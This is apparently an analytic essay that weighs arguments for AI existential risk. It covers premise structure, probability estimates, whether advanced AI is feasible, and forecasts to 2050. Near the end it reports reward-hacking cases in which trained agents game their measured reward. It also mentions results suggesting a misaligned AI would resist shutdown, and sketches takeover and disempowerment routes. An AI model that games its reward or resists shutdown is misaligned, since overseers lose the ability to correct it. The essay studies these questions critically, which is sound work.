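This argument is valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if both lines above it are. Without the second line, the bridging principle, it would be invalid. For example, poisoning a city reservoir is possible, people could do it with attainable means, and it could kill thousands unless someone prevents it. But the city may only need a fence and a guard, because people already know how to protect a reservoir. The three factual premises are true in this case, but it doesn't follow that anyone should do research.

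The bridging principle is easy to overlook because people tend to think it too obvious to state. MIRI does not include one among its four claims, but writes in a note on the third that anyone who wants a better future would be prudent to prioritise research into processes with "high leverage over the future". That principle is about influence rather than danger, so it applies equally to research on how countries write their constitutions. It also gives such research priority, but the post contains no comparison with other uses of the money. Cappelen and colleagues don't need a bridging principle, because they conclude only that there is a threat. Chappell states his openly, which is a good reason to examine it most closely.

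Chappell's principle may be incomplete. The first reader to reply, fergusq, put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade well below 1%. He or she added that even a 1% chance would not justify safety research, because plenty of people already work on the problem and nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell answered the point about probability but said he didn't know enough about safety research to comment on the rest.

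This objection is to the step from danger to research, not to the factual premises. In P6 and P7, Kruel raised similar doubts about one charity, and they apply to the whole field. A complete bridging principle must require that research has some prospect of helping and is unlikely to make matters worse. Otherwise, someone could accept that AI is dangerous and reasonably conclude that people should ban it, or that nothing can be done.

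### Chappell's 1%

The 1% in Chappell's argument is the chance that superintelligence arrives, not the chance that AI kills everyone. The chance of disaster is that 1% multiplied by the chance that superintelligence, once it exists, destroys or disempowers humanity. If that second chance is 1 in 10, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. If it is 1 in a million, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 million, which few people would call a credible risk. Chappell gives no figure for the second chance and does not do the multiplication.

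A critic could say the argument has a gap here, because Chappell's fourth premise is about credible risks of extinction or disempowerment, and a 1% chance that a technology arrives is not by itself a risk of either.

Chappell never calculates a minimum risk, but the words "can't be confident" imply one. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a million is confident that humanity would survive, so they reject Chappell's second premise, and the argument gives them no reason to accept its conclusion. For anyone who accepts the premise, the minimum depends on what "confident" means. If it means at least 99% sure, a person who isn't confident puts the chance of disaster above 1%, which makes the combined risk more than 1 in 10,000. If it means at least 99.9% sure, the combined risk is more than 1 in 100,000, the same figure as in the earlier argument about 80,000 lives.

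This calculation only works for people who can put a number on their doubt. Many can't, and for them the lack of a number may itself be a reason to do the research, since research may supply one. Similarly, a drug regulator can require trials of a new drug without first estimating how many patients it would kill, because the trials are how one finds out. Estimating the probability before deciding whether to do any research would already require some of that research.

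Regulators require drug trials because untested drugs have often turned out to be harmful. Without some similar reason for concern about AI, Chappell's principle would cover every new technology that nobody has studied. Leaving out the number is reasonable in an argument for investigating the danger, but it leaves a real gap in the argument for the precautions that Chappell also recommends. Some of these, such as halting the development of AI, would be very expensive, and a government could hardly decide whether to accept the expense without some idea of the size of the risk.

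The 1% doesn't have to be exact. David Mathers, who defended the argument in the comments, started from a 25% chance of advanced AI within a century, which is 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. Even if the chance for the coming decade is only a fifth of that, it is 0.5%, which he still thought worth worrying about. So Chappell's argument contains a probability, but it doesn't put a value on any outcome or multiply anything by that probability. It passes the middle test as well as the weak and strong ones.

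### Premises that must all be true, and routes that need not be

In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel objected more generally that the case for AI risk was "strongly conjunctive", meaning that many separate claims must all be true. He wrote the probability of an intelligence explosion as the probability that premises P1 to P5 are all true, and warned that he had probably left some out.

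Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives an argument of this kind in a form that suits calculation. It has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan ahead, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
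4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion in all.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Suppose that each premise has an 80% chance of being true if all the earlier ones are. The chance that all six are true is then

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or 26%. A person can find every premise likely and still have to conclude that the catastrophe probably won't happen. At 90% per premise the result is 53%, and at 50% it is about 1.6%. Carlsmith's own estimate in 2021 was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% a year later.

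The arithmetic goes the other way for routes that can each cause a disaster alone. Suppose there are three of them, each has a 10% chance, and they are independent. Disaster is avoided only if all three fail, so its probability is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

or 27%. Three unlikely routes give about the same total as six likely premises. Much of the dispute about conjunction is therefore about whether a given claim is one more thing that has to go wrong or one more way for things to go wrong.

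It also matters which probabilities one multiplies. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the remaining two should go up. Yudkowsky thinks people seldom make this adjustment. He adds that they are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

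Multiplying the probabilities is sound if each one takes the earlier stages into account, as Carlsmith's do. But Kruel's list shows how easily this can go wrong. Anything economically feasible must be physically possible, and anything physically possible must be logically possible, so if P3 is true, P1 and P2 are too. Someone who gives P3 a probability of 80% has already allowed for the chance that P1 or P2 is false, so the probability that all three are true is also 80%. Multiplying three probabilities of 80% gives 51%, because it counts some of the same doubts more than once. The possibility and feasibility premises overlap in the same way.

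A long list of routes can mislead people in the opposite direction. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a total of 65%, and a writer can always think of another ten. The routes may also not be independent. *Why They Disagree* (2025) collects the chains of reasoning that speakers use when they discuss AI risk. In one chain, AI with the wrong goals displaces humanity. In another, AI becomes so much more intelligent than humans that they can't control it. Both chains start with AI that becomes far more capable than people, and if that never happens, neither conclusion follows. Three routes with a 10% chance each could have a total as low as 10%, if they only ever occur together, or as high as 30%, if no two can occur together.

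The schema combines both structures. The feasibility and danger premises must both be true, because AI that nobody builds can't cause a catastrophe. But the danger premise can be true in several ways. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by whether a state, another institution, an individual, an AI system or no one intends it. Humanity has to avoid all five to survive. If there is a 50% chance that people build advanced AI, and each of three independent routes to disaster then has a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one disaster is 27% if AI is built and nearly 14% overall.

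Cappelen and colleagues also multiply probabilities, but they start from the ways humanity could survive. Humanity dies out, or loses its autonomy, only if all four survival stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of success when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each story a 10% chance gets a risk of about 66%, while an optimist who gives each 90% gets 1 in 10,000. A ninefold difference in each story's chance of success therefore produces a 6,561-fold difference in risk. Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist's confidence is unjustified. Even if there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful, keeping the total risk to 5% requires a 75% chance that humanity could survive extremely powerful AI.

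Their result depends on having found all the survival stories. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung points out that several superintelligent systems might exist at once, and that those with good goals might restrain the others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth story in their reply to critics. If it too had a 50% chance of success, it would halve the 6.25% risk. They also accept that their method gives an upper limit on the risk, though they doubt that the true figure is much lower. Carlsmith's estimate errs on the low side, because he considers only AI that seeks power and says that AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways.

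Kruel was therefore right that an argument for AI risk needs several claims to all be true, but we learn little about how likely the conclusion is by counting the claims listed.

### What the newer versions leave out

Kruel's first four premises are all about self-improvement that is "fast, and therefore dangerous", and the fifth is about how quickly people develop AI. He emphasized speed because if AI developed slowly, people might learn from small mistakes and have time to make it safe.

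Newer versions of the argument don't depend on an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith says he focuses less than some other writers on self-improvement, very rapid progress, or one actor taking over the world. MIRI mentions an AI that improves its own software, but only as one of several ways to gain an advantage, along with copying itself and acquiring more hardware. Cappelen and colleagues think self-improvement could produce superintelligence, but that AI may be dangerous without it. Millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities might be dangerous enough if they controlled large parts of the economy and many weapons. Chappell's third premise covers progress without sudden jumps.

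Rejecting the intelligence explosion therefore refutes Kruel's version of the argument but not these. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* still relies on speed, since it starts from the premise that AI will probably change every aspect of life extremely quickly and adds that rapid change is hard to steer. But that premise is about the pace of social change, which could be very fast even if no AI ever redesigned itself.

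Because the newer versions leave out the explosion, they have to explain why people wouldn't notice a slow danger and correct it. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, compares this kind of danger to one in banking. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. Because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, no failures prompted stricter rules until reserves had fallen so low that the whole system was fragile. If AI weakens institutions in this way, there may be few small mistakes to learn from.

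Her example also implies that the bridging principle must apply to AI technology as a whole rather than to one product at a time. Each new system may add so little risk that a rule of caution never applies to it, even if all the systems together are very dangerous.

The newer versions differ on timing too. Carlsmith chose 2070 so that many of his readers could expect to live to find out if he was right, and Chappell focuses on the next decade. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. Someone could accept both of their premises and still think research can wait a century or two, so their argument doesn't support any research now without a further claim about timing.

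### How certain must the premises be?

Kruel objected to founding a movement on speculation. Strange as it seems to rest a conclusion on a premise that may be false, people do something similar when they buy insurance. The homeowner in the earlier example believes that her house might burn down this year, not that it will, and she has excellent evidence for this because houses like hers burn down every year. Her reason for buying insurance is still good if the year passes without a fire.

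An argument for safety research can use the same kind of premise, namely that the evidence makes it credible that people will build advanced AI and that it will be disastrous, not that this will happen. The bridging principle then has to be that if such a catastrophe is credible, people should research how to prevent it. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how much evidence it takes to make something credible, and it helps to separate three grades of support.

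A claim has the weakest grade if nobody has shown it to be impossible. Nobody has shown that the mugger's magic powers in Pascal's mugging are impossible, so a bridging principle that required only this grade would also justify research on defences against magic. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* mocks the opposite mistake of concluding that AI will be fine because nobody has any idea how it will turn out. Total ignorance is an equally poor reason to conclude that AI is dangerous.

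A claim has more support if someone has shown, with an example or a sound argument from known facts, that it is possible. But the event can still be too remote to matter. Kruel pointed out that half a gram of antimatter could match the Hiroshima bomb, and that producing that much would take 2 billion years. An antimatter bomb is physically possible, but that alone is no reason to plan for one.

A claim is credible on the evidence if there are positive reasons to think it may well be true, even if it is more likely to be false. A claim that something can be done can be credible before anyone has shown it. In 1939 nobody had produced a nuclear chain reaction, but the discovery of fission had given physicists good reason to take the possibility of an atomic bomb seriously.

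The possibility premise needs only the weakest grade of support, provided that the feasibility premise has better support, because any good reason to think that people may build advanced AI is also a reason to think that it is possible. The possibility premise matters mainly because a proof that advanced AI is impossible would defeat the whole argument. Kruel objected that no one has proved that an intelligence explosion is possible, but the argument does not need such a proof.

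The feasibility premise has to be credible. In the discussion of Chappell's article, one commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, objected to relying on the opinions of clever people, since many clever people also believe in extrasensory perception. Mathers replied that extrasensory perception conflicts with known physics and advanced AI does not, and that some of the world's most innovative companies are trying to build advanced AI. His first point shows only that nobody has ruled out advanced AI. The second is evidence that people may succeed in building it, though the strength of that evidence depends on how close the companies are.

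The danger premise must also be credible, assuming that advanced AI exists. This requires specific reasons to expect trouble, but Chappell's wording is ambiguous. It could also cover people who lack confidence that humanity would survive merely because nobody has shown that it would.

The premises must also be credible together, not just separately. Suppose a 10% chance counts as credible, and an argument has three premises, each with a 10% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all three are true is 1 in 1,000. Someone who accepts the premises one by one may not notice how small the combined chance is, especially if the argument contains no numbers. The bridging principle therefore has to apply to the whole catastrophe, in which people build advanced AI and it causes a disaster they could have prevented.

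The evidence must also support the right premise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an error called "premise shifting", in which an argument for one premise is mistaken for an argument for another. Its example is Turner and colleagues' mathematical results on power-seeking. On the most natural reading, these results are meant to show that an AI whose goals would disempower humanity is likely to resist being shut down. That would answer people who think they could just switch off a dangerous AI, but it wouldn't show that AI systems are likely to have such goals. Someone could fully accept the results and still think such goals are too unlikely for the danger to be credible.

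## Is advanced AI possible, and can it be built soon?

A human brain is about 1.4 kilograms of ordinary matter, and it can learn, reason and plan. Human-level intelligence is therefore physically possible in at least one arrangement of matter, and anyone who believes that no machine could have it needs to explain what the brain has that a machine must lack. Birds similarly made it hard to argue that nothing heavier than air could fly, although nobody could work out how to build an aeroplane just by watching them.

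### Two arguments from nature

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two arguments of this kind. One is about emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

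By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries. Things that might prevent it include nuclear war, a ban, and a lack of interest.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. The brain would not be a machine in this sense if a nonphysical mind intervened in how it works. He has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but sees little evidence that it affects the brain in a way nobody could emulate. He doesn't regard the matter as settled.

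Other critics accept that the brain is physical but deny that it works like a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose, for instance, thinks that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replies that an AI doesn't have to be a conventional computer. If brains exploit such processes, engineers could in principle build a device that does too. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that a perfect emulation might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, which is the right definition for an argument about safety because a machine that can outplan a government poses the same problem whether or not it has experiences.

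His other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. This assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck or a history too complicated for anyone to repeat. That assumption is hard to check, because anyone who wonders how intelligence arose must live on a planet where it did. Even if it arose on only one planet in a billion, we would still find ourselves on that planet. The argument is therefore much better support for the claim that AI is possible than for the claim that it will come soon.

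Chalmers's published paper defines AI and its more advanced successors, although a critic who heard him give a talk on the subject complained on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, that he refused to define them. The paper's definitions assume that the intelligence of very different systems can be compared on a single scale. Chalmers shows that his reasoning also works for a particular ability, such as programming.

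Neither argument shows that superintelligence is possible. Making a brain emulation more accurate would make it more like the original person, but not more intelligent. Chalmers expects machine learning or artificial evolution to go beyond human intelligence, because people can usually improve such methods once they work. He finds it implausible that humans are as intelligent as anything can be, or as intelligent as anything humans can build, and either would be a remarkable coincidence.

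### Can mathematics describe a mind?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that advanced AI is impossible however fast computers become. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, by which they mean one that evolves, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. They conclude that no program can reproduce what such systems do, because mathematics can model them only in part and for limited purposes.

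The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a process that isn't ergodic from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss decides whether your money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so a large crowd of players gets richer by 5% per round. But a player who starts with $100 and has ten wins and ten losses ends up with

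100 × 1.5¹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ $35

although the average across all possible players after 20 rounds is about $265. A few very lucky people hold most of the money, and the average says little about what will happen to you.

Machine learning relies on a similar regularity. A program's error rate on past examples is a good guide to its future error rate only if the future examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith believe that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that no sample of the past can represent.

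They also answer the argument from the brain, whose strongest form relies on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. They call this principle a conjecture, and add that a simulation would need the equations and starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can obtain. They say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

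This last reply concedes a lot. A person is also just one course of events, and no person can predict an open environment. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation. An exact simulation of a brain would, by definition, have that ability.

An emulation may not need to simulate every particle in the brain, since Chalmers asks only for approximately human behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith object that even a partial disturbance, such as a drug, impairs the brain. But someone who has drunk three beers can usually still hold a conversation and find their way home, so the brain evidently tolerates some inaccuracy.

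Evolution presents a bigger difficulty for Landgrebe and Smith. It shaped human brains entirely in past environments, which contained no parliaments or aeroplanes, and no mathematical model of the brain guided the process. Yet human brains can cope with both. A process that works only on the past can therefore produce something that handles novelty. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution produced an organism, not a computer program. However, they describe themselves as strict materialists, so they can't say that organisms are outside physics, and the possibility premise doesn't require advanced AI to be a program.

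They also accept that simulating the brain could be possible in principle even if, as they believe, nobody can obtain the models in practice. Their impossibility claim is thus mainly about what people can find out. It is an objection to feasibility, which evidence about AI systems can support or weaken.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A second impossibility argument is a theorem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by training it on examples. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a human might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The theorem also assumes that human cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves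 like a human must exist. She only has to find one that fits in her computer's memory.

The standard she must meet looks very low. Let B be the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that a human might show in situation s. With some reasonable chance of success, she has to find an algorithm A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of a situation's description, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but not too fast. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and she must do slightly better.

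van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of n. If the time doubled with each extra binary digit, for example, a description of only 100 digits would take about 10³⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which an earlier result had shown to be intractable. You receive data and must say which of two promised cases holds: some short program predicts the data perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, you could run it on these data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If that program did noticeably better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist. Her method would therefore give you a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which the earlier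 result rules out, so the method can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They regard the apparent successes as decoys, which seem human only until someone tests them properly.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in how the proof treats data. The theorem is supposed to be about data on human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works on data from any source that can be sampled efficiently. Some such sources are unlearnable by design, such as one that generates answers with a cryptographic scrambling function. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is unlearnable in this way. It has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit, such as the fact that people who play chess make legal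 moves.

He tests the proof by changing its subject. If you replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, the same mathematics would prove that no computer can learn to label those photographs. It would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. But computers learned to label the ImageNet photographs in 2012, because the design of the network suited natural images, an example of what researchers call an inductive bias. A proof about advanced AI would have to define "human-like" precisely and then show that no inductive bias could suit human behaviour.

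This objection seems decisive against the proof as written. It doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, as Guerzhoy says explicitly. Language models add some evidence against the proof's conclusion. They predict the next word of human writing far better than chance, even in long passages, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can feasibly do even slightly better than chance at human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that rigorous tests reveal plenty of errors no person would make, but a system can make many such errors and still beat chance.

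Even if someone repaired the proof, it would show only that imitation of humans can't be learned from examples of human behaviour, not that people can't build a machine with human abilities. Advanced AI has to match people at intellectual tasks, but it can do so by very different means. The best chess programs choose moves that no human would, and they win. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* makes the related point that a system can reach human-like judgments through internal representations quite unlike ours.

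The theorem also assumes the premise that advanced AI is possible, because it grants that a suitable program exists. The same is broadly true of *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), which uses formal logic to argue that nobody can call a system generally intelligent without specifying the tasks, and that no system can certify its own general intelligence. This is a good reason to distrust announcements that advanced AI has arrived. But it leaves open whether a machine could outperform people at most of the intellectual work they do now, and *The Relativity of AGI* disclaims any argument against progress in AI.

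### What AI systems could do by autumn 2026

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the objection "Superintelligence is Impossible" separately from "No Obvious Path to Get to AGI from Current AI", where AGI means advanced AI. The second objection is more serious, because something can be possible even if there is no clear way to build it, as with Kruel's example of an antimatter bomb.

One way to judge whether there is a path to advanced AI is to measure how long a task AI systems can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, largely in software. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR gave a figure of at least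 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than 270 times the figure for GPT-4, which was released about three years earlier.

The trend is steep, but its exact slope is uncertain. METR's January figures imply that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of task models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.2 months. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent results by up to 20%, or less than six weeks of progress at one doubling every four months.

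A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is about seven doublings from 16 hours. If each doubling takes four months, AI systems would reach year-long tasks in the summer of 2028. If each takes seven months, they would reach them in the spring of 2030. But we can't currently tell from the measurements whether the trend is continuing, because METR has too few tasks longer than 16 hours and considers figures above that length unreliable. A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs, and real work is seldom as tidy as a test. Extending the trend to 2028 also means guessing that AI systems can complete months-long tasks with only more of the same abilities they use for hours-long ones.

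AI companies now report that their systems do part of the companies' AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

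These companies have products to sell, and they did the measuring themselves. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. OpenAI's agents needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). In an independent check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results in both cases. On this evidence, AI systems can do much of the labour of research but are still poor judges of the quality of the results.

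Scores on standard tests are also somewhat suspect. Landgrebe and Smith discuss SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems on which the best systems scored around 80%. When OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On a later version that included code the models couldn't have seen, leading systems initially scored about 23%, although its problems were also harder. Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad tests don't show that the ability is missing.

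Landgrebe and Smith do predict, however, that machines will fail on tests that keep their material secret and constantly renew it. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests this prediction. It uses small interactive games without instructions, which people can solve, and the organisers withhold the games used for official scores. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026 and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. With software that helped it manage its memory, Astra scored 99.9%. The foundation does not claim that this makes Astra an AGI, and games are far simpler than the open world that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. Still, the result is the opposite of what their prediction would suggest.

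A better reason for doubt is that existing tests barely cover some abilities. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that behaviour alone reveals too little about certain brain functions for AI to learn them easily. Their examples include learning throughout life and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. They find that tests concentrate on what AI has already mastered. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum (2026) doubts that learning patterns in language on a large enough scale will be sufficient, since there is far more to intelligence than language. If they are right, current methods need additions, which could delay advanced AI by years or decades. Tenenbaum still thinks that language combined with other methods will get researchers a long way.

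### Fast and slow forecasts

The people closest to the work tend to give the earliest dates for advanced AI. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast of about 1,900 people in July 2026 was October 2032 for the first general AI system.

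The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median member gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) in 2047. The definition is demanding because it requires the system to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

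The year 2050 is easy to misread, because it applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough overall chance for the experts:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40% by 2050. If the chance were the same every year until then, it would be about 19% per decade. These experts presumably expect less in the next ten years than in the ten after that, but even a fifth of that rate is nearly 4%.

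Neither group has earned much trust on this question. Chalmers collected some older forecasts that proved too early. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted an intelligence explosion by 2021, a forecast he later disowned. But forecasters have lately made the opposite mistake too. In another 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

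### Does "no known path" make it unlikely?

Fergusq, the AI researcher who answered Chappell in January 2026, was far more sceptical than almost all of these forecasters and put the chance of superintelligence well below 1% per decade. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than the AGI in most of the forecasts, but fergusq saw little or no evidence that either would arrive soon. Fergusq wrote that current models cannot notice which skills they lack and then learn them efficiently, and that almost all of the past decade's progress, apart from the Transformer, a network design from 2017, came from scaling up old ideas. Fergusq also argued that nobody knows which further breakthroughs are necessary, and that the burden of proof is on those who make the extraordinary claim that such AI is near.

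Fergusq supported this with a story from 1843. The engineer Luigi Menabrea had written excitedly about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, and his translator, Ada Lovelace, warned that people tend to overrate a new subject at first and then undervalue it once they are disappointed. Computing must have seemed to be advancing very fast at the time, but nobody built a general-purpose electronic computer for another century.

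Chappell replied that Lovelace and Menabrea could have been 99% sure of hitting an obstacle and still have been right to think rapid progress more likely in their decade than in most others. He thinks superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade that already has surprising progress and worried experts than in a random decade. He thought no one could credibly deny that a historian listing the 50 or 100 greatest periods of breakthrough before superintelligence would include the present one.

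A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can be used to check how much the record of failure proves by itself. If something has never succeeded in n attempts, and there is no other evidence, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). Researchers have been trying to build intelligent machines since the 1950s. If each of those seven decades counts as one attempt, the chance of success in the next decade is 1/9, or 11%. If the count starts in 1843, the chance is 1/20, or 5%. It falls below 1% only after 99 failed decades.

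Laplace's rule overestimates the chances of hopeless projects. After seventy years of failed attempts to build a perpetual motion machine, it would also assign an 11% chance of success in the next decade. The rule does show that past failure alone doesn't justify a figure below 1% for AI, even though it can't establish that the figure is 11%. Physics gives us a reason to dismiss perpetual motion, and fergusq needs a comparable reason to be so confident about AI.

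The reason fergusq offered was that current technology is irrelevant to superintelligence and "something else entirely is required". Chappell's defender Mathers pointed out that one can believe this without being certain of it. Suppose you are 90% sure that current methods are irrelevant, and that if so, the chance of success within a decade is 0.1%. If they are relevant, suppose the chance is 10%. The total is

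0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

Nearly all of this total comes from the possibility that you are wrong about the technology. To get it down to 0.2%, you would have to be about 99% sure that you are right, which is a lot of confidence on a question on which the field's experts disagree.

Fergusq objected that we should judge experts' arguments instead of counting their names, and that AI companies would say advanced AI was close whether or not they believed it. The second point is a good reason to give little weight to the companies' predictions. Mathers answered that investors lose money if they fall for exaggerations, so their willingness to invest is some evidence that the technology is promising. Fergusq had seen investors pay millions for ideas without a product and was unconvinced. Investment bubbles do happen, and this evidence is weak. Mathers also noted that Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus,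 two prominent critics of current methods, had suggested that advanced AI might be about 10 or 20 years away. Their estimates are harder to dismiss because they have no reason to exaggerate what language models can do.

Bouchard raised a different objection, that a 2% chance of advanced AI within a decade is unfalsifiable. If the decade passes without it, someone who said 2% can claim to have been right, and so can someone who said 0.002%. But this objection also applies to fergusq's figure. Saying "less than 1%" means claiming to be more than 99% sure, which carries a burden of proof too, so it isn't the default when nobody has proved anything.

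The evidence since January makes that burden heavier. When Fergusq wrote, the longest horizon in METR's table was a little over five hours. Within months, METR could no longer measure the best system properly. The ARC-AGI-3 results bear on the complaint that models can't work out unfamiliar things for themselves, though learning a small game is much easier than learning a profession. Most importantly, AI systems now do a substantial amount of the engineering in AI research. Even if advanced AI requires something else entirely, current technology may help people find it, which would make current technology relevant. The two rejected projects in Kirgis and colleagues' study show that this help is limited, but they don't make it reasonable to be 99% sure that it won't lead to advanced AI within ten years.

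The evidence still doesn't establish that advanced AI is near. Fergusq may be right that a fundamental idea is missing, and the next decade could resemble the century after Lovelace. But the feasibility premise requires only that advanced AI could credibly arrive within a period people already plan for, and governments plan pensions, power stations and schools several decades ahead. A child who started school in 2026 at the age of five will be 29 in 2050, the panel's median year. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040 but that it would probably arrive before 2100, and someone who still holds that view can accept the premise.

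## Would advanced AI be dangerous?

An AI system could destroy people without hating them, either by pursuing a goal its makers never intended or by doing what a murderous owner asks. It could also become so useful to so many institutions that people gradually stop being in charge. The danger premise requires only one of these routes to be credible.

### An AI with the wrong goals

Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they can measure, which may differ from the behaviour they want. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* collects examples from simple systems. One agent was rewarded for having as few dry tomatoes as possible in view, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Because its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, it turned the brick on end and let go instead of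 stacking it.

Even a sensible reward can teach an agent the wrong goal. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to pursue keys as well as chests. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

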